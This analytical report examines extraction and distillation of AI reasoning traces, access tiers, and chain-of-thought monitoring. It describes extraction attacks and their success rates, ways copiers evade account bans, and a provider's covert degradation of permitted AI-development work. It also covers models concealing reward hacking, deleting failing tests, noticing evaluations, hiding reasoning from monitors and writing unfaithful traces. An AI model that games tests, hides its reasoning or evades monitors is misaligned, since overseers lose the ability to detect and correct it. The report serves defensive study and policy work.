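Retiring old keys matters because published logs still contain reasoning blocks. New labels can't protect those blocks, and someone may find another way to have them decoded. Panfilov and colleagues report that their attacks stopped working, but they don't say whether any company retired its keys. Until a company does, a developer's only safe course is to delete reasoning blocks from a log before publishing it.

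### Refusals and filters

Binding controls where a block can go, but the model that legitimately receives it must still read it. This is why Panfilov and colleagues write that encrypted blocks "can never be more than semi-hidden". Secrecy then depends on the model not repeating the text and on filters catching it if the model does.

OpenAI uses adversarial training, in which the model is trained to refuse attacks that have worked before. The training also includes ordinary requests for an explanation, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse those too. Classifiers, models that sort text into categories, check incoming requests for extraction attempts and outgoing answers for leaked reasoning. O'Shei notes that the classifiers also check what the model sends to outside tools, because a model could put its reasoning into a search request or a command instead of its answer.

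Anthropic introduced a two-stage classifier and says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. A business sending a million legitimate requests could lose up to 1,000 of them if its traffic were typical. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic charges for blocked requests. OpenAI's November document doesn't include a rate of wrongly blocked requests. A low extraction rate is hard to judge without knowing how many legitimate requests the filter blocks, because a filter that blocked everything would stop all extraction.

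### What Anthropic's 90 to 99% measures

Anthropic announced on 12 October 2026 that, on "early evidence", its new methods had reduced the data copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle quotes the company as saying that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. This figure is more realistic than a laboratory test in one respect, because it is based on real copiers who chose their own methods and had a strong incentive to keep trying.

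The figure counts only the extraction that Anthropic notices. If copiers had learned to disguise their requests, the count would fall just as it would if the defence had worked. The figure also covers only Anthropic's own infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞. Anthropic had said in February that copiers' networks spread their traffic across its API and other companies' cloud platforms, so some of that traffic may have moved to those platforms. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* that the company has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, and those bans may account for part of the fall.

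Even a true reduction of 99% might leave a copier with enough traces. Someone who had been extracting a million would still get 10,000, the number of queries Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiments on trace inversion. The percentage alone doesn't show whether copiers were taking anywhere near a million traces before.

### What OpenAI's test measures

OpenAI published results from an internal test on 20 November. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded, as 日本時事新聞 reports them.

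| What the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, protections at launch | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated protections |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI chose the six AI models that acted as attackers. They had access only to what an outside customer would see, and they adapted their attacks to the target's replies. This is a harder test than a fixed list of old attacks.

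OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after its August repairs had stopped Panfilov's method. As the first column shows, attacks by OpenAI's own testers on reasoning from earlier requests still succeeded more than half the time, so blocking the published attack had not solved the wider problem.

The improvement since then looks large, but the model and the protections both changed, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. OpenAI has begun adding some of the new protections to GPT-6 Astra. Testing that model before and after the change would separate the two effects.

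Averaging over six attackers can also hide a strong one, and a copier would use the best attacker available. If all six made the same number of attempts and only one ever succeeded, that attacker's success rates against GPT-6.2 Astra would be 1.2% for earlier requests and 5.4% for current ones.

Neither 日本時事新聞 nor O’Shei says how much of a trace an attacker had to obtain for an attempt to count as successful. If the test required a nearly complete copy, an attacker who got the first half would have failed, even though the early steps held most of the training value in the automata experiments by Altabaa and colleagues. If a single leaked sentence counted as a success, the low rates are more reassuring.

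How much these rates matter depends on what the attacker wants. If each attempt yields at most one trace, collecting 10,000 traces from earlier requests would take about 18,500 attempts at a success rate of 54.0% and 5 million at 0.2%. An operation of that size would be expensive and hard to hide. Someone after one password needs only one success. At 0.2%, 500 independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one, if the provider didn't ban the account first.

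Traces are now easier to extract during a current request than from the blocks customers send back, because binding restricts only those blocks. During a current request, the trace is already in the context of the model writing the answer, and only refusals, filters and account bans protect it. OpenAI could tighten its encryption further without changing the 0.9%.

The test also can't rule out flaws that the attackers had no chance to find. The compaction flaw came from an interaction between two features, and 日本時事新聞 does not say whether the six attackers could use compaction or other features that handle old reasoning. The results also don't show how well the defences hold up against a team of human experts working for months. OpenAI recommends that other developers keep a record of every successful attack and repeat it whenever they update their defences. This would catch an old flaw that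 had returned, but finding a new one still depends on people like Green and Xint, or on the provider noticing careless copiers.

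## What does this mean for tiers of access?

An access tier is a class of users who receive a defined set of models, outputs and permissions. A provider might show the public only answers, add summaries for verified businesses, and let a few outside evaluators read full traces. This makes sense because answers, summaries and traces leak different information. But tiers are hard to enforce, and people copying models have got around them by spreading queries over thousands of accounts.

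### What each release gives away

| Released | Exact recovery | Content leakage | Capability transfer | Metadata leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | No | Only what the model repeats | Some, and more if the copier can check answers automatically | Length, through the bill and response time |
| Summaries | No | Whatever the summarising model repeats | Usually more than answers | A rough hint of length |
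| Full traces | Yes | Everything in the trace | Usually the most of any text | Exact length |
| Token probabilities | Nobody has shown this for traces | Hidden prompts, in tests on small models | More than the same text without them | The model's width, and changes to the model |
| Weights | Not for past sessions | Nothing from other users' sessions | The whole skill | The full architecture |

A tier that reveals more of the model's skill may reveal less private information, so the rows don't form a single scale from safe to dangerous. Weights give away the whole skill, but they wouldn't reveal the phone number in the 17 × 24 trace unless the provider had trained the model on that chat. A summary of that trace might contain the phone number but be almost no help to a rival trying to copy the model's multiplication. A provider therefore has to consider separately who might copy the model and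 whose private details could be exposed.

Anyone can join the public tier, so a provider should assume that some of its users are trying to copy the model. The provider has to show them the model's answers. It can reasonably show summaries of the model's reasoning too, if it accepts that these help a copier somewhat.

A verified business has a stronger claim to its traces. Most of the private details in them came from the business itself, so showing it the text leaks little. The main risk is that someone there will train a model on the traces. Many businesses want the provider to keep none of their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system for screening this traffic while the data stays in cloud storage the customer controls. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and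 planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

Approved security researchers mostly need permission to get answers the model would refuse to give the public, rather than access to its reasoning trace. For example, someone testing a hospital's network may want attack code. That code appears in the answer, so the researcher can do the job without the trace. But an outside evaluator checking whether a model's reasoning matches its behaviour needs exact traces, and perhaps a version of the model without safeguards.

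Government testing institutes have much the same needs as other evaluators. An agency deciding whether to punish a foreign company for copying a model needs the account records, payment details and network addresses that connect the traffic to that company, but it does not need the traces.

### Pooled accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs used proxy services that resell it and replace banned accounts with new ones. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' queries with those of unrelated customers.

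Each query could look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. An honest analyst might write the same prompt. The warning sign was that variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

A limit on each account doesn't stop this kind of copying. Suppose, using illustrative prices, that a copier pays $173.28 for 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini, about 1.7 cents each, and $2 for every fraudulent account.

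| Queries allowed per account | Accounts needed | Queries collected | Cost of queries | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | $173.28 | $20 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | $173.28 | $200 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | $173.28 | $2,000 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 10,000 | $173.28 | $5,000 |

The copier collects the same 10,000 answers in every row. The total cost is N × (p + c/k), where N is the number of queries, p the price per query, c the cost of an account and k the number of queries an account makes before reaching its limit or being banned. A lower limit only makes the copier buy more accounts, so it achieves little while accounts are cheap. If identity checks raised the cost of an account from $2 to $50, the copier in the second row would pay $5,000 for accounts instead of $200, and honest customers could still send 100 queries each.

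The February accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. At that rate, 15 accounts could make 10,000 queries. The July campaign against OpenAI spread its requests much more thinly, averaging four per user in the figures Johnson reports for 24 and 25 July. No useful service could set a per-user limit that low, so a provider has to look for patterns across accounts.

Those patterns are harder to see when traffic passes through several companies. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of a copier who reaches GPT-5.5 through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon at once, so that each company sees only part of the campaign. Amazon also promises its cloud customers that it won't share their inputs and outputs with the companies that make the models. This protects honest businesses but also makes a copier harder to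 spot.

### What the February campaigns show about traces

The February report is good evidence that copiers can collect visible outputs at scale, but it doesn't show that anyone obtained Claude's hidden traces. DeepSeek's requests for imagined reasoning would have produced new text instead of the original trace. Anthropic describes Moonshot as "attempting" to extract and reconstruct traces and gives no success rate. MiniMax, which accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges, targeted coding and tool use, and much of that work appears in the visible output.

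The report doesn't say how many exchanges sought reasoning either. CNAS mentions a separate campaign, documented by Google, with over 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting chains of thought. That is a clearer sign of demand for traces, though it doesn't show how many were recovered.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that the February exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, the developers of the open model Olmo 3 fine-tuned it on a 20-billion-token dataset. But the article calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact", because training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes the weaker model worse.

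CNAS argues from the same estimate that even a third of the total would exceed "by orders of magnitude" DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data, which the research group Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. A third would be 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The labs also took unequal shares. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set.

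### Weaker products and onward sharing

Putting a company's best model in a higher access tier does little to protect its hidden reasoning if a cheaper product can reveal it. Panfilov and colleagues recovered reasoning traces from strong models by having weaker models transcribe them. Anthropic now restricts which models can read each other's reasoning. According to the *Preserved thinking* page of its developer guide, Claude Fable 5.1 can read reasoning from Claude Opus 5, but not the reverse.

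Honest developers who send easy steps to a cheaper model lose Fable's reasoning only during those steps, because Fable can use its earlier reasoning again when the conversation returns to it.

The weak product may belong to another company. 许 reports that Anthropic has urged other developers and platforms to build similar defences, because copiers will otherwise turn to less protected models. A copier who wants general coding skill may not care much which leading model it comes from.

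Tiers also fail when a trusted user passes material on. The developers who published encrypted traces in their session logs did this by accident. A researcher might do it deliberately, by releasing 10,000 readable traces so that others could check a finding. Any rival could then train on those traces, even if the researcher's account were closed afterwards.

CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has trained a model on the outputs of American models, other developers can distil from that model. They don't need an account with the original provider, so its access tiers don't affect them.

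Thieves can also take over a trusted account. Anthropic reports that some attempts to misuse its models involved stolen business credentials, and that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Even a thorough identity check at signup doesn't show who is using the account later.

### The tier rules of 2026

Anthropic's current rules depend on the model and the age of the customer's account. *Preserved thinking* (the help page, not the developer guide of the same title) sets the cutoff at 31 August 2026. Its main rule stops customers from editing the earlier part of a conversation and then sending Claude's old reasoning back with it, because copiers had used such edits to make Claude print the reasoning.

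| Model | New accounts can edit history and keep reasoning | Older accounts can edit history and keep reasoning | Only the original or linked accounts can reuse reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | No | No | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 | No | Yes | Not listed |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse among them. Exempting existing accounts gave customers time to adapt, but it also makes an old account more useful than a new one to someone trying to copy a model. A reseller that holds accounts from before the cut-off can still edit conversations on four of the six models. Applying the rule to everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, removes that advantage.

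The help page says only the account that created a trace can "read" it, meaning that only that account can have the model use it. Customers see encrypted text whichever account they use. Accounts within one organisation normally link automatically, but if a contractor continues a client's session from an unlinked account, the service drops the earlier reasoning. The rule protects leaked logs and stops copiers from moving their collected sessions to new accounts after a ban.

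Even a program that updates the date in its system prompt at midnight breaks the rule against editing. The service then returns an error, unless the developer has set it to drop the old reasoning.

Anthropic also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people most often used those routes to set up fraudulent accounts. A tier that offers easier terms to people who seem trustworthy gives a copier a reason to pose as one of them. OpenAI improved its sign-up controls after the July campaign, and some of its customers must verify their organisation before they can see summaries.

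Other rules make repeated attempts more expensive. 许 reports that Anthropic lowers the usage limits of accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and that it has banned some accounts within two hours of an attack. Anthropic resumed charging for blocked requests on 24 September 2026. In the cost formula, fast bans reduce k and charges for blocked requests raise the price of each trace obtained, and neither measure requires lower limits for other accounts.

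### The dispute over Fable 5

A provider can also move a customer to a lower tier without telling them. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Fable 5 that it would limit the model's help with "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems used to train large models. The customer would get no warning. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, which lists three possible methods: changing the prompt, adjusting the model's activations as it ran, or adding a small set of specially trained weights.

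These hidden measures targeted people building AI models, whether or not they were copying Claude. Users could already see Anthropic's measures against suspected distillation and its measures for cyber security, biology and chemistry. Anthropic estimated that the hidden measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

For the affected customers, a secretly degraded answer is worse than a refusal. A developer who gets a refusal can use another model, while one who gets a degraded answer may spend days looking for the fault in their own code. Degraded answers would also mislead an evaluator, who might report that Fable 5 was bad at designing training systems when the safeguard had caused the poor result. Hiding the intervention does help the provider, because unwanted users can learn from visible refusals which requests to reword.

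After protests from researchers, Anthropic announced on 10 June that it would make the safeguard visible. From that week, flagged requests would openly fall back to the weaker Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for refusals, according to a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). Willison reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic also apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

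The restriction remained. Willison thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, attacked the unequal access. In a post that Fortune quoted, he proposed that the lab with the best model should agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else should have access.

### Security and inspection

Anthropic worries about copies that lack safeguards. As evidence, it says that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. CNAS adds that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan worked on a system that used a DeepSeek model. This shows that the Chinese military uses such models, but not how much distillation improved them.

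CNAS accepts that nobody can currently measure that contribution. A direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS argues that the companies' efforts are evidence enough, because running these campaigns for no benefit would be "a remarkable strategic error". This is a fair reason to think distillation helps, but it is little evidence of how large the benefit is, and even less of how much the benefit depends on exact traces.

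In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before adopting new restrictions. This matters for tiers because restrictions immediately burden honest users. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use.

O'Shei makes the developers' case for inspectable reasoning, which is that users have paid for the trace and that it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Suppose an agent can't get a program to pass its tests and writes in its trace that it will delete them. A developer who can read the trace can stop the agent before it does this, instead of finding out afterward from its actions.

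A provider could meet part of this need by letting each verified business open a few traces a month from failed runs. If the allowance were 20 traces and a convincing fake business cost $500 to set up, collecting 10,000 traces in a month would take 500 fake businesses and $250,000. A per-account limit is much more useful here than in the public tier because each account is expensive to fake. Stolen credentials would still lower the cost, and a rich lab might be willing to pay the full price, so this allowance would suit a model used for ordinary software work better than one with unusual skill at cyber attacks.

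### US policy on distillation

The US government has taken up the security case. In a memorandum issued on 23 April 2026, NSTM-4, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. According to CNAS, the memorandum previewed steps to help companies defend themselves and to hold the copiers accountable. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter such copying.

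By July, administration officials were threatening sanctions on Chinese companies, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on 23 July that technology could also help solve the problem. The surge of extraction requests that OpenAI later disclosed began the next day. An article in Just Security argues that the government should use its existing legal powers in escalating phases.

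Sanctions need reliable attribution. Anthropic says it identified the three labs with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. OpenAI published no technical evidence when it linked part of the July campaign to Moonshot. A company can ban an account on suspicion, but a government should at least see the evidence itself before it punishes a foreign firm that a competitor has accused.

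The policy also covers fewer people than the companies' own rules do. CNAS limits "adversarial distillation" to copying for a foreign adversary or organisations it controls, while the Frontier Model Forum uses the term for unauthorised copying more generally. The bill refers to "entities of concern". An American start-up that trained a competing model on Claude's answers would break Anthropic's terms of use but fall outside the CNAS definition. As CNAS describes them, the memorandum and the bill target copiers abroad, which leaves providers to decide which customers can see a trace.

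### Supervised access for evaluators

Evaluators can inspect a model closely without taking its traces away. Deep access under agreement already has a precedent. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave the two governments' AI testing institutes early versions of safeguards and several versions of its models, from completely unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. Anthropic found that this deeper access helped the testers discover more sophisticated weaknesses.

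The same approach could work for reasoning traces. Evaluators would write their own test questions, so the traces would contain no private customer details. They would read the traces on the provider's machines and take away only their findings, such as error rates and short quotations that both sides had checked.

Controlling where evaluators read traces matters more than limiting how many they read, because a limit low enough to hinder someone copying the model would also prevent evaluators from finding rare faults. Evaluators need about 1,100 traces to estimate how often a common fault occurs, to within 3 percentage points. If a model plans something harmful in one trace out of 1,000, they need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Studying that behaviour properly could take 10,000 or more, and Zhang and colleagues trained a student model on 10,000.

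Supervised reading has its own weaknesses. It protects a password less well than a large training set, because someone could memorise or photograph a few traces. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis unless they get the same access. Evaluators also need a way to confirm that the traces they are shown are the ones the model produced, and that the model they are testing is the one customers use. If the provider alone decides who may inspect its models, it can turn away an evaluator whose last report was unwelcome.

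## Which monitoring schemes depend on secrecy, and do they survive a leak?

Providers use chain-of-thought monitors, which are people or programs that read reasoning traces, to detect misbehaviour. These monitors can still read every trace after a leak. But a monitoring scheme can assume that the public doesn't see the traces, which a leak makes false, or that the model doesn't know how the provider monitors it, which a leak could gradually make less true. It can also assume that the provider can read the reasoning that matters. A leak doesn't affect this last assumption, which is becoming less true for other reasons.

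| Scheme | What has to stay secret | Effect of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Provider reads traces it hasn't trained for appearance | Nothing, strictly speaking | Pressure to start training them |
| Provider counts on the model not knowing that a monitor reads its trace | The monitor's existence | The scheme may fail |
| Provider reads traces and actions together | Much less | Probably small |
| Provider reads a random sample of sessions | Which sessions it will pick | None, if it picks again at random |
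| Outsiders read summaries | Nothing | Outsiders can check summaries against traces |

### Why leave traces untrained?

In 2024, OpenAI justified hiding traces by arguing that they are informative only if nobody trains them to look acceptable, and that customers shouldn't see such untrained text, which may contain, for instance, a rude remark about the user. Hiding the traces lets the company leave such remarks in.

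A leak ends a trace's secrecy but doesn't stop the provider from monitoring it. For example, a coding agent might write in its trace that it will delete the tests its program can't pass. If a stranger decodes that trace a day later, the provider's monitor can still read the sentence and raise an alarm.

If embarrassing traces circulate, the danger is that the company will train the model not to write them. Someone will propose this, and the simplest method is to penalise the model whenever a trace mentions deleting tests. The model can avoid the penalty by leaving the tests alone or by deleting them without saying so. If deleting them also earns the reward for a program that passes, the training rewards the model for hiding the deletion.

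Baker and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a model against a trace monitor can encourage it to conceal reward hacking (cheating on whatever measure the training rewards), according to the summary in *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026). In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, warned that trace monitoring may be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

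A company that accepts this could still show its traces, while promising not to train them and warning that they are rough notes. That promise is easier to keep while the traces are secret than after they leak.

The events of 2026 give little evidence about whether a company would keep the promise after a leak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published about five weeks after the company stopped the July extraction campaign, says OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct pressure from grading affected Astra's traces. But much of the model's training may have come before the campaign, and OpenAI closed the leak, so it never had to operate with its traces public.

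Hiding traces from customers hasn't always kept them from being graded in training either. OpenAI accidentally graded some models' hidden traces during reinforcement learning. The company investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have substantially affected monitoring. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

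Some of the damage from such training may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) studied models whose traces had become less useful to a monitor, in some cases through direct pressure from one. Training the traces to retain as much information as possible about the model's output substantially restored what a monitor could detect. The same training also helped with models that had not been degraded.

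That result suggests that "leave traces untrained" is too broad a rule, because rewarding a trace for being informative may add evidence, even though rewarding it for looking acceptable can remove it. But the researchers knew how they had damaged their models. A company that had spent years training its traces to look acceptable might not know what was missing from them, and would have trouble telling a full repair from a partial one.

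### What if the model knows about the monitor?

The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. A design is hard to keep secret for long because too many people have to know it, and it is slow to replace, whereas a key is short and easy to change. Encrypted reasoning blocks seem to follow this principle, since the encryption method is a public standard and the provider keeps only the key secret.

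A monitor that works only while the model is unaware of it fails Kerckhoffs's test. Monitoring is hardly secret anyway. OpenAI said it was interested in monitoring traces in the post that introduced o1, and its system cards describe what different monitors can see. In April 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) released most of OpenAI's datasets for testing how well monitors work, along with scoring code. Outsiders can now find mistakes in the tests and run them on other companies' models.

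Later models could also learn about monitoring from a leak. If someone posts a leaked trace or a description of a monitor, a developer may collect the page as training data, and the next model may learn, for example, that companies search traces for admissions of cheating. This would undermine monitoring only if the model also recognised when a monitor was probably reading and wrote differently as a result.

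There is evidence that models recognise such situations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of the runs of one evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Neither observation shows where the models got the idea. A model can suspect a test because it looks artificial, which is different from knowing how a particular monitor works.

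Any link to published material is still conjecture. OpenAI hasn't established why Astra became harder to monitor, and some of its findings point to a different cause.

That evidence comes from tests of control, in which researchers tell a model to solve a problem while obeying a rule about its trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this and that their control decreased with more training after the initial stage. But by September, among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 obeyed the rule in 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. Astra could alternate capital and lowercase letters throughout a physics calculation and get the answer right.

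OpenAI found that Astra's control increased especially during reinforcement learning. If documents about monitoring in the initial training data fully explained this control, most of it should have been present before reinforcement learning began. The documents could still have made the control easier to develop.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that both reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase control. Leaked traces are model-written text, so they could contribute, but they would be a tiny share of the training data. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 traces. If someone published readable copies of all of them, and each was as long as an average DeepSeek-R1 trace, they would total about 1.9 billion tokens, or 0.02% of a 10-trillion-token training set.

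A small share can still matter, because a model can learn a fact from relatively few documents. A direct test would train two copies of a small model, one with the leaked traces and monitor descriptions and one without, and compare how they write when monitored. Until someone runs this test, the effect of a leak on later models is plausible but unproven.

The tests measure whether a model can control its trace when explicitly instructed to. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI reported no figures on how often models leave things out of their traces in ordinary use. AISI also found that models have trouble maintaining this control when a trace runs to tens of thousands of words.

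### What a monitor can keep as its key

A provider can apply Kerckhoffs's principle to monitoring by publishing the general method and keeping only replaceable details secret. For example, it could announce that people read 1% of sessions in full, chosen at random after the sessions end. A model that knew this still couldn't tell which sessions to behave in. If it misbehaved in 300 sessions, the provider would have a 95% chance of reading at least one of them. A leak of last month's sample wouldn't help the model evade next month's. The provider can likewise replace unpublished test questions if they leak.

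Random reading works only if the reader recognises the misbehaviour. Unlike a cipher, which doesn't need the enemy's cooperation, a trace monitor depends on evidence that the model itself writes, so even perfect secrecy doesn't help if the model writes nothing useful.

Actions are harder to leave out than reasoning, because an agent can't delete a file without issuing a command. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its trace made it write less and lowered that monitor's success rate, while a monitor that also saw its actions caught every case. A leak would therefore do less damage to a provider's monitoring that covers both the trace and the actions.

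Some misbehaviour, however, can't be recognised from a model's actions alone. If a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills, its wrong answers look like honest mistakes. A monitor needs some view of the model's reasoning to tell the difference.

### Reasoning the provider can't read

A provider can store a model's entire reasoning trace and still miss the reasoning that matters, because the network computes a great deal before it writes each token. For example, a model might answer 17 × 24 with "408" immediately, without writing 340 or 68. Whatever calculation it did is in the activations, and the trace is empty. This is harmless for simple multiplication, but it becomes a problem for monitoring when a model can do the same with harder tasks.

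AISI measures this ability by having the model answer competition mathematics problems without writing any working. It then finds the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. Difficulty is measured by how long a strong student would need to solve the problem. According to the system card, AISI put GPT-5.6 Sol at 3.6 minutes and Astra at 30.9, nearly a ninefold increase between successive models.

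According to 凤凰网科技, AISI's December report gave about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for the models AISI had tested before. The reason for the higher estimates isn't clear, but both pairs of figures show a jump of roughly the same size. AISI warned in the system card that some problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result.

A student would need only seconds to think of deleting a failing test, so a model at Astra's level doesn't need a written trace to come up with simple misbehaviour, even if it usually writes one. A plan with many dependent steps is more likely to need one. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text, so if a task is too hard to do without writing, the relevant reasoning should still appear in the trace.

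The loss also appeared when nobody asked Astra to hide anything. OpenAI used tests that Guan, Wang and colleagues developed in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In these tests, a second model, the monitor, answers questions about what the first model did. The score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

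Monitors that read only the trace scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. Some were empty or nearly so. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more. A provider may therefore be able to recover some of the loss by having the model reason longer, but it would pay for the extra computing, and customers would wait longer.

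Monitors that read only actions and answers did better on Astra than on its predecessor. Part of that improvement came about because Astra was worse at hiding one kind of misbehaviour, not because it was more open. Monitors that also read the traces generally did worse on Astra, so its clearer actions didn't make up for its less informative traces.

The traces that Astra does write are harder to follow than those of earlier models. AISI could generally understand them, but found a compressed style and more unclear phrases. Someone at OpenAI who knew the internal terms would probably understand some of those phrases, so an outside reader is at a further disadvantage even with the full text.

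Better training seems to be making the problem worse. In its November study, OpenAI found that models get better at reasoning without text as their perplexity falls, that is, as they predict text more accurately. Developers aim to lower perplexity in the initial stage of training, so they can't easily avoid this side effect. Some changes to the network's design also improve reasoning without text. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

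凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

When a model does more of its reasoning without writing it out, its trace omits those steps whether or not it is kept secret. This trend might also hinder copiers, because a stolen trace would contain fewer steps for a student model to learn from.

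A provider could look for the missing reasoning in the activations, which it can read while the model runs. OpenAI is investigating this and says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It hasn't said what the limit is. *Monitorability Is Trainable* offers some encouragement because its training also improved the predictions of simple detectors that read activations. But *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, argues that OpenAI has no promising backup plan and that trace monitoring probably won't do its current job a year from now.

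### Can outsiders judge a model from summaries?

A trace is faithful if it reports what led to the answer. Researchers can test this by changing something in the question. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, then switches to C when the researchers add a note that a professor favours C. A faithful trace would include the note as a reason for choosing C, whereas an unfaithful one would give only other reasons. *Learning to Be Monitored* recounts that Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 both found cases in which hints changed models' answers but the traces didn't acknowledge them.

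Astra has the same weakness. In a set of health questions that OpenAI calls "Patient Opinion", the added material shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces seemed independent of that material. This happened even in long traces. Astra's visible answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a customer reading only the answer could sometimes have spotted it.

A model's answers aren't a dependable substitute for its reasoning trace. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading when compared with its own trace. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't appear to do this. An outsider who sees only the outputs can't tell whether a model does this.

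A summary adds another place where evidence can be lost. If, for illustration, the trace mentions an important influence 60% of the time and the summarising model keeps 70% of those mentions, the reader learns of the influence in 42% of cases, provided every summary arrives. AISI had planned to rely on summaries for monitoring during its cyber evaluations, but in its tests of Astra through the ordinary user API, up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. If 80% were missing at random, the 42% would fall to about 8%.

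Measurements of how much summarising a model's reasoning weakens monitoring are harder to interpret. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared monitors with and without access to reasoning in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). Access increased the detection rate for hidden side tasks by more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5, whose traces were complete, but by much less for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose traces METR could see only as summaries.

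Summarising may explain part of the difference, but METR points out that monitors caught Claude very often even without its reasoning. If a monitor already catches 90% of cases, even perfect traces can add at most 10 percentage points. A fair test would compare the same monitor's performance on full traces and on summaries from the same runs. The provider could easily run this test because it has both.

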